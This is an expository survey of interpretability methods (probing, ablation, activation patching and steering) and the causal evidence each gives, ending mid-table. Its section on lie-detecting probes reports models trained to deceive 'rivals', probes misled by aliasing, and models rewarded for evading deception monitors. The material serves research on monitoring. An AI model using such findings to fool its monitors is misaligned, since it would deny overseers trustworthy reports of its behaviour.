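# Interventional and correlational evidence from inside neural networks

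## Observing a network's activations and changing them

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training. Nobody writes down how the trained network does its task, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out by studying activations, the values that the network's parts compute when it runs on an input. Researchers can get correlational evidence by recording activations over many inputs and looking for correlations with something of interest, such as the topic of a text or the network's answer. They can also overwrite some activations in the middle of a run and see how the answer changes, which gives interventional evidence. These two kinds of evidence support different conclusions.

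Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

### How a transformer computes the next token

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes one run of the model, called a forward pass, as a series of additions. The model first looks up a vector for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer adds its output to this stream, and later layers read from it. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for instance, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

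Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) part. The attention part has several heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one. When the weight on a token is large, researchers say that the head attends to it. The head then takes the weighted sum of the residual-stream vectors at those positions, multiplies it by its own matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer act independently and that their outputs add up, so researchers can study each head separately.

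The MLP processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, determines how much of the neuron's fixed output vector is added to the stream.

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the stream at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a further function (softmax) converts them into probabilities. Because every component wrote to the stream by addition, the logits split into parts:

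logits = (token's starting vector + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix

So each component makes a direct contribution to the score of "Mary", say, which one can compute separately. It also makes an indirect contribution through whatever later components do with its output, and no such sum displays that. (There is a small complication. Transformers rescale the stream before reading from it, so the split is exact only if one holds the scale fixed.)

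The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for properties along directions. A direction is a line in the space of activation vectors, and researchers treat a vector's position along that line as the amount of some property, such as how positive the sentiment of the text is. A property may also need a subspace of several dimensions. The stream has room for many such subspaces. A typical attention head works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to subspaces that do not overlap. Researchers have to test whether a given property has a direction in a given model, and whether the model uses it.

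### Which name comes next

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a small task that recurs throughout this literature. The task is to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) aims to explain how GPT-2 small does this. GPT-2 small is an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, tiny by current standards.

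They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 generated sentences the mean was 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. The measure ignores every other word the model might produce, and the average probability of the right name was only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model on its own run of the task, so GPT-2 small's measured performance on IOI depends a good deal on how the task is run and scored.

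Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. It fell most for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero). Without intervening, they then found that these three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The more strongly a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues called them name-mover heads. Earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads, reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, John, so that they attend to Mary instead. The whole explanation involves 26 heads, including some "backup" heads that take over the copying only when the name movers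 are removed.

The evidence for the name movers is both correlational and interventional. The attention weights show what the heads do when the network runs unmodified, and the replacements show that the output depends on these heads.

### Four operations on one vector

Suppose a component of a network produces an activation vector of two numbers. On the sentence in which John gives the drink, the vector is (2, 1.5). On the same sentence with Mary as the giver, which makes "John" the right answer, it is (−2, −1.5). Downstream of the component, the network computes the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" as twice the first number. The second number has no effect.

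A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. The researcher collects activation vectors from many inputs, labels each with the property, and fits a rule that predicts the label. Here, the rule "if the second number is positive, the answer is Mary" would be correct for both sentences, and applying it doesn't change the vector.

*Ablation* replaces the vector with an uninformative value to remove the component's contribution. Common choices are zeros and the component's average over a reference set of inputs. Suppose that average is (0.5, 0).

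*Activation patching* replaces a component's vector with the one it produced on another input. Here, the researcher runs the network on the sentence in which John gives the drink and inserts the vector from the sentence in which Mary gives it.

*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activation while the network runs to change its behaviour. The vector is added to the original value and does not replace it.

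| Operation, on the sentence where John gives the drink | Vector that later layers receive | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1.5) | 4 |
| Probe | (2, 1.5) | 4 |
| Ablation with zeros | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Ablation with the average | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Patching from the other sentence | (−2, −1.5) | −4 |
| Steering by (−3, 0) | (−1, 1.5) | −2 |
| Steering by (0, −3) | (2, −1.5) | 4 |

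The probe found a number that tracks the answer perfectly, but steering along that number has no effect. A probe on the first number would have been just as accurate, so accuracy could not have shown which of the two the network uses. Replacing the component changes the logit difference by 4, 3 or 8 points depending on the replacement, and all three figures are correct measurements of its effect.

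### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the standard account of why observation and manipulation answer different questions. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2018), he sorts causal questions into three levels and argues that information from one level cannot by itself answer questions at a higher one.

Association concerns what one learns from observing. It is typically written P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has observed x. For example, observing a symptom makes a disease more likely. Intervention concerns what happens if one acts. Pearl writes this P(y | do(x)), the probability of y given that one has set x, and his example is whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. A shop cannot learn from its past sales data what will happen if it doubles the price, because customers react to the new price and earlier price rises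 may have happened in quite different circumstances. Counterfactuals concern a particular case that has already happened, such as whether a headache that stopped after an aspirin would have stopped without it.

For a name-mover head in GPT-2 small, the three questions might run as follows.

- Association: over many IOI sentences, can one predict the model's answer from the activation of head 9.9?
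- Intervention: if one replaces that activation with its average, how far does the logit difference fall over those sentences?
- Counterfactual: on this one sentence the model answered "Mary"; would it have answered "John" if head 9.9 had produced a different vector?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the same levels to a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from some layer, they conclude only that refusal is decodable there, not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activations under study and the refusal. If an edit at the layer changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about this edit under the conditions tested. It does not yet show that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, and it guarantees nothing about new kinds of attack.

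### What counts as a clean intervention

Not every manipulation is good evidence of a cause. *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a barometer. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the needle's position predicts storms. If someone sets the needle by hand, the prediction fails because the needle no longer depends on air pressure. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | needle at x) differs from P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle at x)) equals P(storm). The second number in the invented network above is like the needle, because the input sentence changes it and also determines the answer by another route.

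Woodward's ideal intervention is a "surgical" change to X that can affect Y only through X. He sets four conditions. The intervention must be the only thing that determines X, overriding X's usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Nothing that causes the intervention may affect Y by such a route either. And the intervention must leave Y's other causes, those not on the path through X, unchanged.

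Ordinary experiments can easily break these conditions. Patients given a useless drug may still recover because they expect to, in which case being treated affected the outcome, but not through the drug. If an experimenter sets a barometer's needle based on the air pressure, the needle will still predict storms.

Overwriting an activation comes unusually close to an ideal intervention. The software changes only the stored numbers, and the later layers then compute as usual. Steering is a partial exception because it adds a vector to the original value, so the earlier layers still affect the result. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a hard intervention, which fixes a variable at a constant, from a soft one, which replaces the variable's function with a new one. Adding a vector is soft in this sense.

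But all of this holds for the vector one overwrites. Researchers usually care about a property that the vector carries, and the conditions are much harder to meet for a property. In the invented network, patching overwrote only the chosen vector, but this swapped both numbers at once. When the answer flipped, nobody could tell from that run alone which number was responsible.

### What an experimenter knows after an edit

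Experiments in medicine and economics also have a limitation that experiments on networks do not. As Pearl notes, researchers cannot take the people who received a drug and run them again without it. A clinical trial estimates an average effect by comparing groups, but it cannot show what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment. With a network, the experimenter can run the same input through the same weights again with one activation changed. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example. A network with two hidden units receives the input (0, 1). The units take the values −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, which gives the prediction "false" because it is below zero. Setting the first unit to 1.34 on the same input, an increase of 1.68, raises the output by the same amount to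 0.48 and changes the prediction to "true".

This involves no statistics. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a network as a deterministic causal model, in which a fixed input and a fixed edit always give the same activations and output. Chance comes in afterwards, if a program draws the next token at random from the probabilities. Even counterfactuals, Pearl's third level, look tractable here. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) describes computing a counterfactual in three steps: infer the hidden background conditions from what actually happened, make the change, and work out the new result. Inferring the background is the hard part with a patient, but a network's entire background is its input, which the experimenter already has. Joshi and colleagues are nevertheless wary of counterfactual claims about language models, and researchers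 disagree about how well Pearl's levels fit this kind of work.

A researcher who wants an average over many sentences again faces statistical uncertainty, but reducing it takes little computation. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, 738 randomly drawn runs are enough to estimate the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence, if the researcher fixes the number of runs beforehand. The estimate applies only to the population of sentences and edits from which the runs were drawn.

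More runs do not resolve the remaining doubt, which is whether the effect of an edit explains how the unedited network works. Geiger and colleagues observe that in one sense people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they have every weight and can compute every activation. They lack an account that a person can follow and that is true to what the network does. An edit is only indirect evidence for such an account, because the researcher measures an altered network. If she ablates head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, she can measure exactly how much the logit difference falls. But to explain why the unedited network outputs "Mary", she has to assume something about how the rest of the network behaved during the edit. Other heads may have changed what they do in response, or the replacement vector may have put the later layers in a state that no ordinary sentence produces,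 so that the effect came about by a route the unedited network never uses.

Unlike interventional evidence, correlational evidence comes from the network as it ordinarily runs, but it cannot separate the activations that the output depends on from those that merely vary with them. Which claims about the unedited network can an edit support that observation cannot? And what else must be true before the exact result of an edit counts as evidence for those claims?

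## What a probe's accuracy shows

Suppose a probe predicts some property of a text from one layer's activations and is right 97 per cent of the time. This accuracy is direct evidence only that the property is *decodable*, meaning that some rule recovers it from these activations on inputs like those in the test set. Researchers have also drawn two stronger conclusions from results like this. One is that the network *represents* the property, meaning that the activations vary with the property itself and not only with something that accompanied it in the data. The other, stronger still, is that the network *uses* the property, meaning that the output would change if the activations carried a different value of it.

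### A perfect probe for a property with no effect

Another invented network for the IOI task has a component that produces two numbers. The first depends on who gives the drink, and the second on where they give it. Later layers take the answer from the sign of the first number and multiply the second by zero.

| Giver | Place | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | store | (1, 1) | Mary |
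| John | park | (1, −1) | Mary |
| Mary | store | (−1, 1) | John |
| Mary | park | (−1, −1) | John |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether this component carries the place, and all her sentences come from the first and last rows. A probe for the place will be perfectly accurate, but it may rely on the first number, which tracks the giver. If she then edits the activation along the probe's direction, the answer will change, and she may wrongly conclude that the place affects the answer. The place and the giver always vary together in her data, so she can't distinguish them with either the probe or the edit.

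With sentences from all four rows, a perfect probe for the place has to use the second number, so the researcher can now say that the component represents the place. But the output still doesn't depend on that number. More probing would never reveal this, because a probe uses only the activations and not the layers after them. She would have to overwrite the second number and see that the output stays the same, or find that the later weights multiply it by zero.

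### Control tasks

A probe has its own adjustable numbers, so a flexible one may learn to do the task on its own, using any information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They probed ELMo, an early non-transformer language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "drink" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

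A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on the real tags, but the larger one could have memorised most of its answers. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point.

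Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like language. A control task always gives "love" the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag, whereas in English "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where it judged selectivity to be misleading. Its new kind of probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this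 to the mistaken assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Activations that identify each word clearly will help any probe to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe. A probe that memorises scores badly on this measure because it takes many bits to describe.

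Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property. Even if that is right, selectivity doesn't measure whether the network uses the property, so it would not have revealed the zero in the later weights to the researcher above.

### Properties that the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether networks encode properties that don't help with their task. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one version of each network only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help, and another version on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both versions for tense, using separate sentences.

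For a network that averages its states over the sentence, the probe identified tense correctly 82.8 per cent of the time when tense had been useless in training and 82.9 per cent when it had been useful. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The experiment covered four kinds of network (none of them transformers) and three properties: tense, whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether the object was. In all twelve comparisons, the probe's accuracy on the two versions differed by at most 2.7 points.

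Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the accuracy for tense in the averaging network fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. That was still above chance, and again the accuracy hardly depended on whether tense had been useful for the task. In an artificial version of the experiment, the task was to say whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could tell from the network's state whether the "c" was there, at well above chance, although the "c" was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller states encoded it less.

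This design shows that training never rewarded the use of tense. But researchers would have to change the tense carried by the trained network's activations to find out whether it would give the same answer.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from the activations of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's last layer and removed the directions it used from every activation vector. They repeated this on what was left, with a new classifier each time, until no classifier was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the resulting vectors to BERT's word-prediction step and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.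 BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94 per cent, which is so high because the words were not masked in this experiment.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
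| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85 per cent of the time, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Erasing information about coarse parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, whereas erasing random directions would have lowered it by only about 4.

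Elazar and colleagues also concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance, since the rank correlation over the six properties was close to zero (p = 0.871). But six points can hardly establish that there is no relationship, and raw accuracy overstates how well a probe decodes a property like named entities, where always guessing the most common label is right 86 per cent of the time. Using each probe's gain over that guess instead gives a rank correlation with the damage of 0.77 on the same figures. The damage also depends on how much was removed. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them leaves very little information of any kind, and for grammatical dependency the random control was nearly as destructive as the real erasure. These objections do not affect the result for phrase boundaries, which were easy to decode but made no difference to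 the prediction.

Even there, the conclusion covers only what happens after the erasure, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers can sometimes restore it. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech in any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered them with accuracies only 6 to 13 points below normal. They advise caution about causal readings.

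### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Probes are now proposed as lie detectors, because a probe that decodes the truth from a model's activations might reveal when the model's output contradicts information encoded in those activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how such a probe can fail for the same reason as the probe for the place in the invented network.

In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Suppose one trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true bit is then always the same as the answer the game requires, so the training data doesn't determine which one the probe tracks. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the required answer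 will get the truth backwards.

The measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random case where the bit is 1 than to a random case where it is 0. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gets 0. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward, in three separate runs, until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. A linear rule could therefore still recover the truth perfectly, though someone who had only the first score might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The letters standing for 0 and 1 changed from trial to trial, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting which letter was coming. The second probe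 had about twice as many training examples, including correctly labeled lies, which someone monitoring a model not yet caught lying may not have.

Checking the probe on more conversations with allies would not have exposed the problem. In another test, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. When tested on one wording, a probe trained on that wording and a probe trained on another were both perfect with allies. On the same trials with rivals, the probe trained on that wording scored 0.080 and the other scored 0.986.

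Jayabahu tried three kinds of edit to test whether the model uses the bit that the better probe recovers, and none of them settled it. Patching the entire residual-stream vector from an ally conversation into a rival one, about halfway through a reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B, changed the answer in at least 99 per cent of trials, but this swaps everything at once, including who the speaker is and what answer the game calls for. Erasing the truth direction changed nothing, but this doesn't show that the model ignores the bit, because a new probe could still recover it perfectly afterwards. Removing up to eight directions did not get rid of it either. Steering along the better probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 lies truthful in the reward-trained Gemma, and where steering did work, the worse truth probe often supplied the more effective direction.

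This is a single-author preprint about one game with one-letter answers. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt rather than the model's knowledge. In one variant, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe on Gemma was then at chance through layer 16 and perfect by layer 24, which does not look like copying. However, the model lied to only about half of the rivals in this variant. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains the failures of lie detectors that other researchers have reported, but the result means that a score below chance is not, by itself, evidence that a model has lost or hidden the truth.

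### Do routing statistics predict the effect of removing an expert?

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few experts and gives each a weight. OLMoE, for example, has 64 experts per layer and uses eight per token. To make such models smaller, developers rank the experts by some statistic, such as how often the router chooses them, and remove the lowest-ranked ones. This ranking uses a correlational measure to predict the result of an intervention.

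Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested the prediction directly. They used four statistics for each expert: how often the router chooses it, the average size of its activation, how much its activation varies, and its average weight when chosen. At each of 200 tokens, they ranked the experts in use by one of these statistics, replaced the top-ranked expert's output with zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Then they did the same with the bottom-ranked expert. If a statistic identifies the experts that matter most, removing the top-ranked expert should worsen the model's prediction more than removing the bottom-ranked one.

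The researchers ran this test for all four statistics at five layers in each of three models, 60 tests in all. None met their criterion, which corrected for the number of tests and required two different significance tests to agree. The average difference was always less than 0.23 standard deviations, and its sign varied from layer to layer. When they ranked the experts by the router's weight for the particular token instead of by a statistic over the whole corpus, one effect of 0.231 standard deviations, at OLMoE's last layer, met the criterion.

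Results from Engmann and colleagues help explain why removing experts by these statistics works in practice. They removed seven of the eight active experts at single layers of OLMoE. In the layers they tried up to layer 9, the average loss rose by less than 0.083, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct token by 0.92 or more, so almost any choice of experts would have looked harmless there. At the last layer, removing seven raised the loss by 0.431, equivalent to a factor of about 0.65.

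The 60 tests are also limited because a statistic has little to predict in layers where hardly any expert matters. The last layers are therefore the fairer test, and the evidence there is less clear. At the last layer of one model, Qwen1.5-MoE, the variability statistic had a 95 per cent interval of 0.08 to 0.36. The centre of that interval, about 0.22, is almost as large as the effect that passed, but Engmann and colleagues set the result aside because their second significance test was much less decisive. The audit supports the claim that none of the four statistics is a reliable guide across layers and models. It is weaker evidence that the statistics carry no information, and Engmann and colleagues claim only that they found no reliably positive effect.

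Other work finds that observation can identify experts that matter for particular tokens. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) removed the expert with the highest weight on a given prompt. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one such expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) labelled experts in OLMoE by what seemed to activate them, then used the labels to write new prompts. On most of these prompts, the expert was among the top eight direct contributors to the word it was supposed to promote. This measures what the expert writes towards the output, but the study did not test whether removing the expert would change the output. Neither result contradicts the audit, which tested whether averages over a corpus predict which of several active experts matters more at a given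 token.

### When correlation is enough

A probe can be good enough to predict or monitor what a model will do, whether or not the model uses the direction the probe found, as long as the correlation holds on the inputs where people rely on the probe. Jayabahu cites probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) that scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in their training data. But he also cites Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who found that deception probes averaged 0.376 outside their original domain, across four models, after further training that did not target the probes. According to Kumar (2026), a change of writing style reduced probes to chance, and training them on more varied styles fixed this. Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded models for evading their monitors and found that probes that check each token separately became highly vulnerable. A monitor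 therefore needs to be retested whenever the model or its inputs change, and the tests should include cases where the property occurs without the features that usually accompany it, or those features occur without the property.

A probe can also give useful negative evidence, as Ravichander and colleagues point out. If a linear probe with enough training data does no better than chance on new examples, then that kind of probe cannot find the property in those activations, which counts against any explanation that needs the property to be linearly present there. The network may still have the information. In the variant of Jayabahu's game with two quantities, the bit follows from which quantity is larger and which way the rule runs. At layers 8 and 16, probes recovered both of these perfectly, so the activations contained everything needed to work out the bit, but a probe for the bit itself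 scored 0.442 and 0.530. Too few examples, the wrong token position or a nonlinear code could also make a probe fail on information that the network has.

Finally, correlations can help researchers decide where to intervene, because nobody can try every edit on a large model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict, from an activation vector in a model's written reasoning, whether patching with that vector will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with vectors from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. All 50 real probes reported for the main layers beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.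 Unlike the routing statistics, these probes were trained on the results of actual edits. Each probe covers a single task and layer, and might not work for others.

If a shortlist includes a property that doesn't matter, researchers will find that out when they edit the network, though they will have used some extra computation. Leaving out a property that does matter is a greater risk, because nobody then tests it. In BERT, the probes for phrase boundaries beat always guessing the most common label by about 25 points, and the probe for named entities beat it by only 7. A researcher who ranked the six properties by this gain and erased only the top five would have tested both phrase-boundary properties, which did no damage when erased, but not named entities, even though erasing them lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points.

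## What patching and ablation measure

Patching and ablation measure how much a component affects the network's output. The result depends on what the researcher substitutes for the component's activation, which prompt she uses, and how she scores the output. Two careful experiments on the same component can therefore give very different results.

### What to write in place of an activation

*Zero ablation* makes a component add nothing to the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. A head may add nearly the same vector on every input. Later layers that always received this vector during training may work badly without it, even if it carries no information about the input.

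*Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set, and *resample ablation* replaces it with the component's output on one input drawn at random from such a set. Both keep the component closer to its usual range, but according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete only the information that varies across the reference set. If every sentence in the set is in English, for example, ablating an attention head leaves in place whatever it contributes to processing English. Finding no effect therefore does not show that the model could do without the head altogether.

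Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared these methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They ablated each attention head and MLP in turn and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. They also replaced each activation with the one from a matched sentence containing different names, and compared the resulting ranking of components by importance with the ranking from each ablation method. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.828 for resample ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

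Li and Janson then searched for the constant vector that did the least damage when it replaced each component's output. For the median component, this constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeros and 33.0 per cent as much as its average output. None of these constants carries any information about the input, so most of the damage from zeros must come from something other than the loss of information. The zeros may put later layers into a state they never normally reach.

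The choice of replacement can also determine whether a proposed circuit looks complete. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test that keeps a circuit's components and replaces all the others. The model's prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3 per cent when they were resampled activations. Zeros gave the better result because they also deleted components outside the circuit that normally lower the score of the predicted word.

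### Noising and denoising

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that store the language of the prompt, because both prompts name the same landmark. Patching a component that has the same activation on both prompts has no effect, however important the component is.

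*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes patching as an experiment with three forward passes. The researcher runs the model once on the *clean* prompt, which produces the behaviour she wants to explain, and once on the *corrupted* prompt. In the third pass, she can patch from the clean run into the corrupted one or the reverse.

- In *noising*, she runs the clean prompt and inserts one component's activation from the corrupted run. If the behaviour breaks down, the model needed the clean activation.
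- In *denoising*, she runs the corrupted prompt and inserts one component's activation from the clean run. If the behaviour returns, the clean activation was enough to restore it.

(Some papers call noising "resample ablation", even though the replacement comes from a matched prompt and not a random one.)

A component can be needed without being enough, or the reverse. For example, suppose two small networks each have components A and B that are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. One network outputs max(A, B), and the other outputs min(A, B).

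| Run | A | B | max(A, B) | min(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the max network, noising A has an effect of 0, because B is still 1 and keeps the output at 1. Denoising A raises the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1, so A is sufficient but not necessary for an output of 1. In the min network, noising A lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Denoising A has an effect of 0, because B is still 0 and keeps the output at 0, so A is necessary but not sufficient.

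The same holds for B. A researcher who noised only one component of the max network at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters, even though noising both drops the output to 0.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as an OR gate and an AND gate. An OR structure can arise in a transformer when several heads do the same job in parallel or when a backup head can take over. An AND structure can arise when one head depends on the output of an earlier one.

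Denoising a component can restore a behaviour that also depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the information the head copied. Denoising the head alone does not restore it, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising shows that the completion depends on the head, the neuron and both words.

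### The part of an effect that depends on the rest of the network

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, studies how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through a particular intermediate variable. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses it to work out exactly how the results of noising and denoising differ.

Let Y(p, m) be the output score when the network runs on prompt p with one component's activation taken from prompt m. Y(clean, clean) is the score from the ordinary clean run, and Y(clean, corrupted) is the score from the run with noising.

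natural indirect effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

pure indirect effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Noising measures the natural indirect effect, and denoising measures the pure one. (Pearl's original definition gives the name "natural" to what is here the pure effect.) Subtracting the pure effect from the natural one leaves the interaction:

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

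It follows that

natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

For component A in the max network, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the natural effect is 1 − 1 = 0. In the min network, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the natural effect is 0 + 1 = 1. A negative interaction means the component has less effect when the rest of the network runs on the clean input, and a positive one means it has more.

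Because A and B interact, neither the noising effect nor the denoising effect measures a component's share of the output. In both networks, the output differs by 1 between the clean and corrupted runs. In the max network, the effects of A and B add up to 0 by noising and 2 by denoising. In the min network, they add up to 2 by noising and 0 by denoising.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 IOI sentences. The corrupted version of each sentence had three unrelated names, none repeated. The score was the logit difference between the two names in the clean sentence.

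| Head | Role in the circuit | Pure effect (denoising) | Interaction | Natural effect (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
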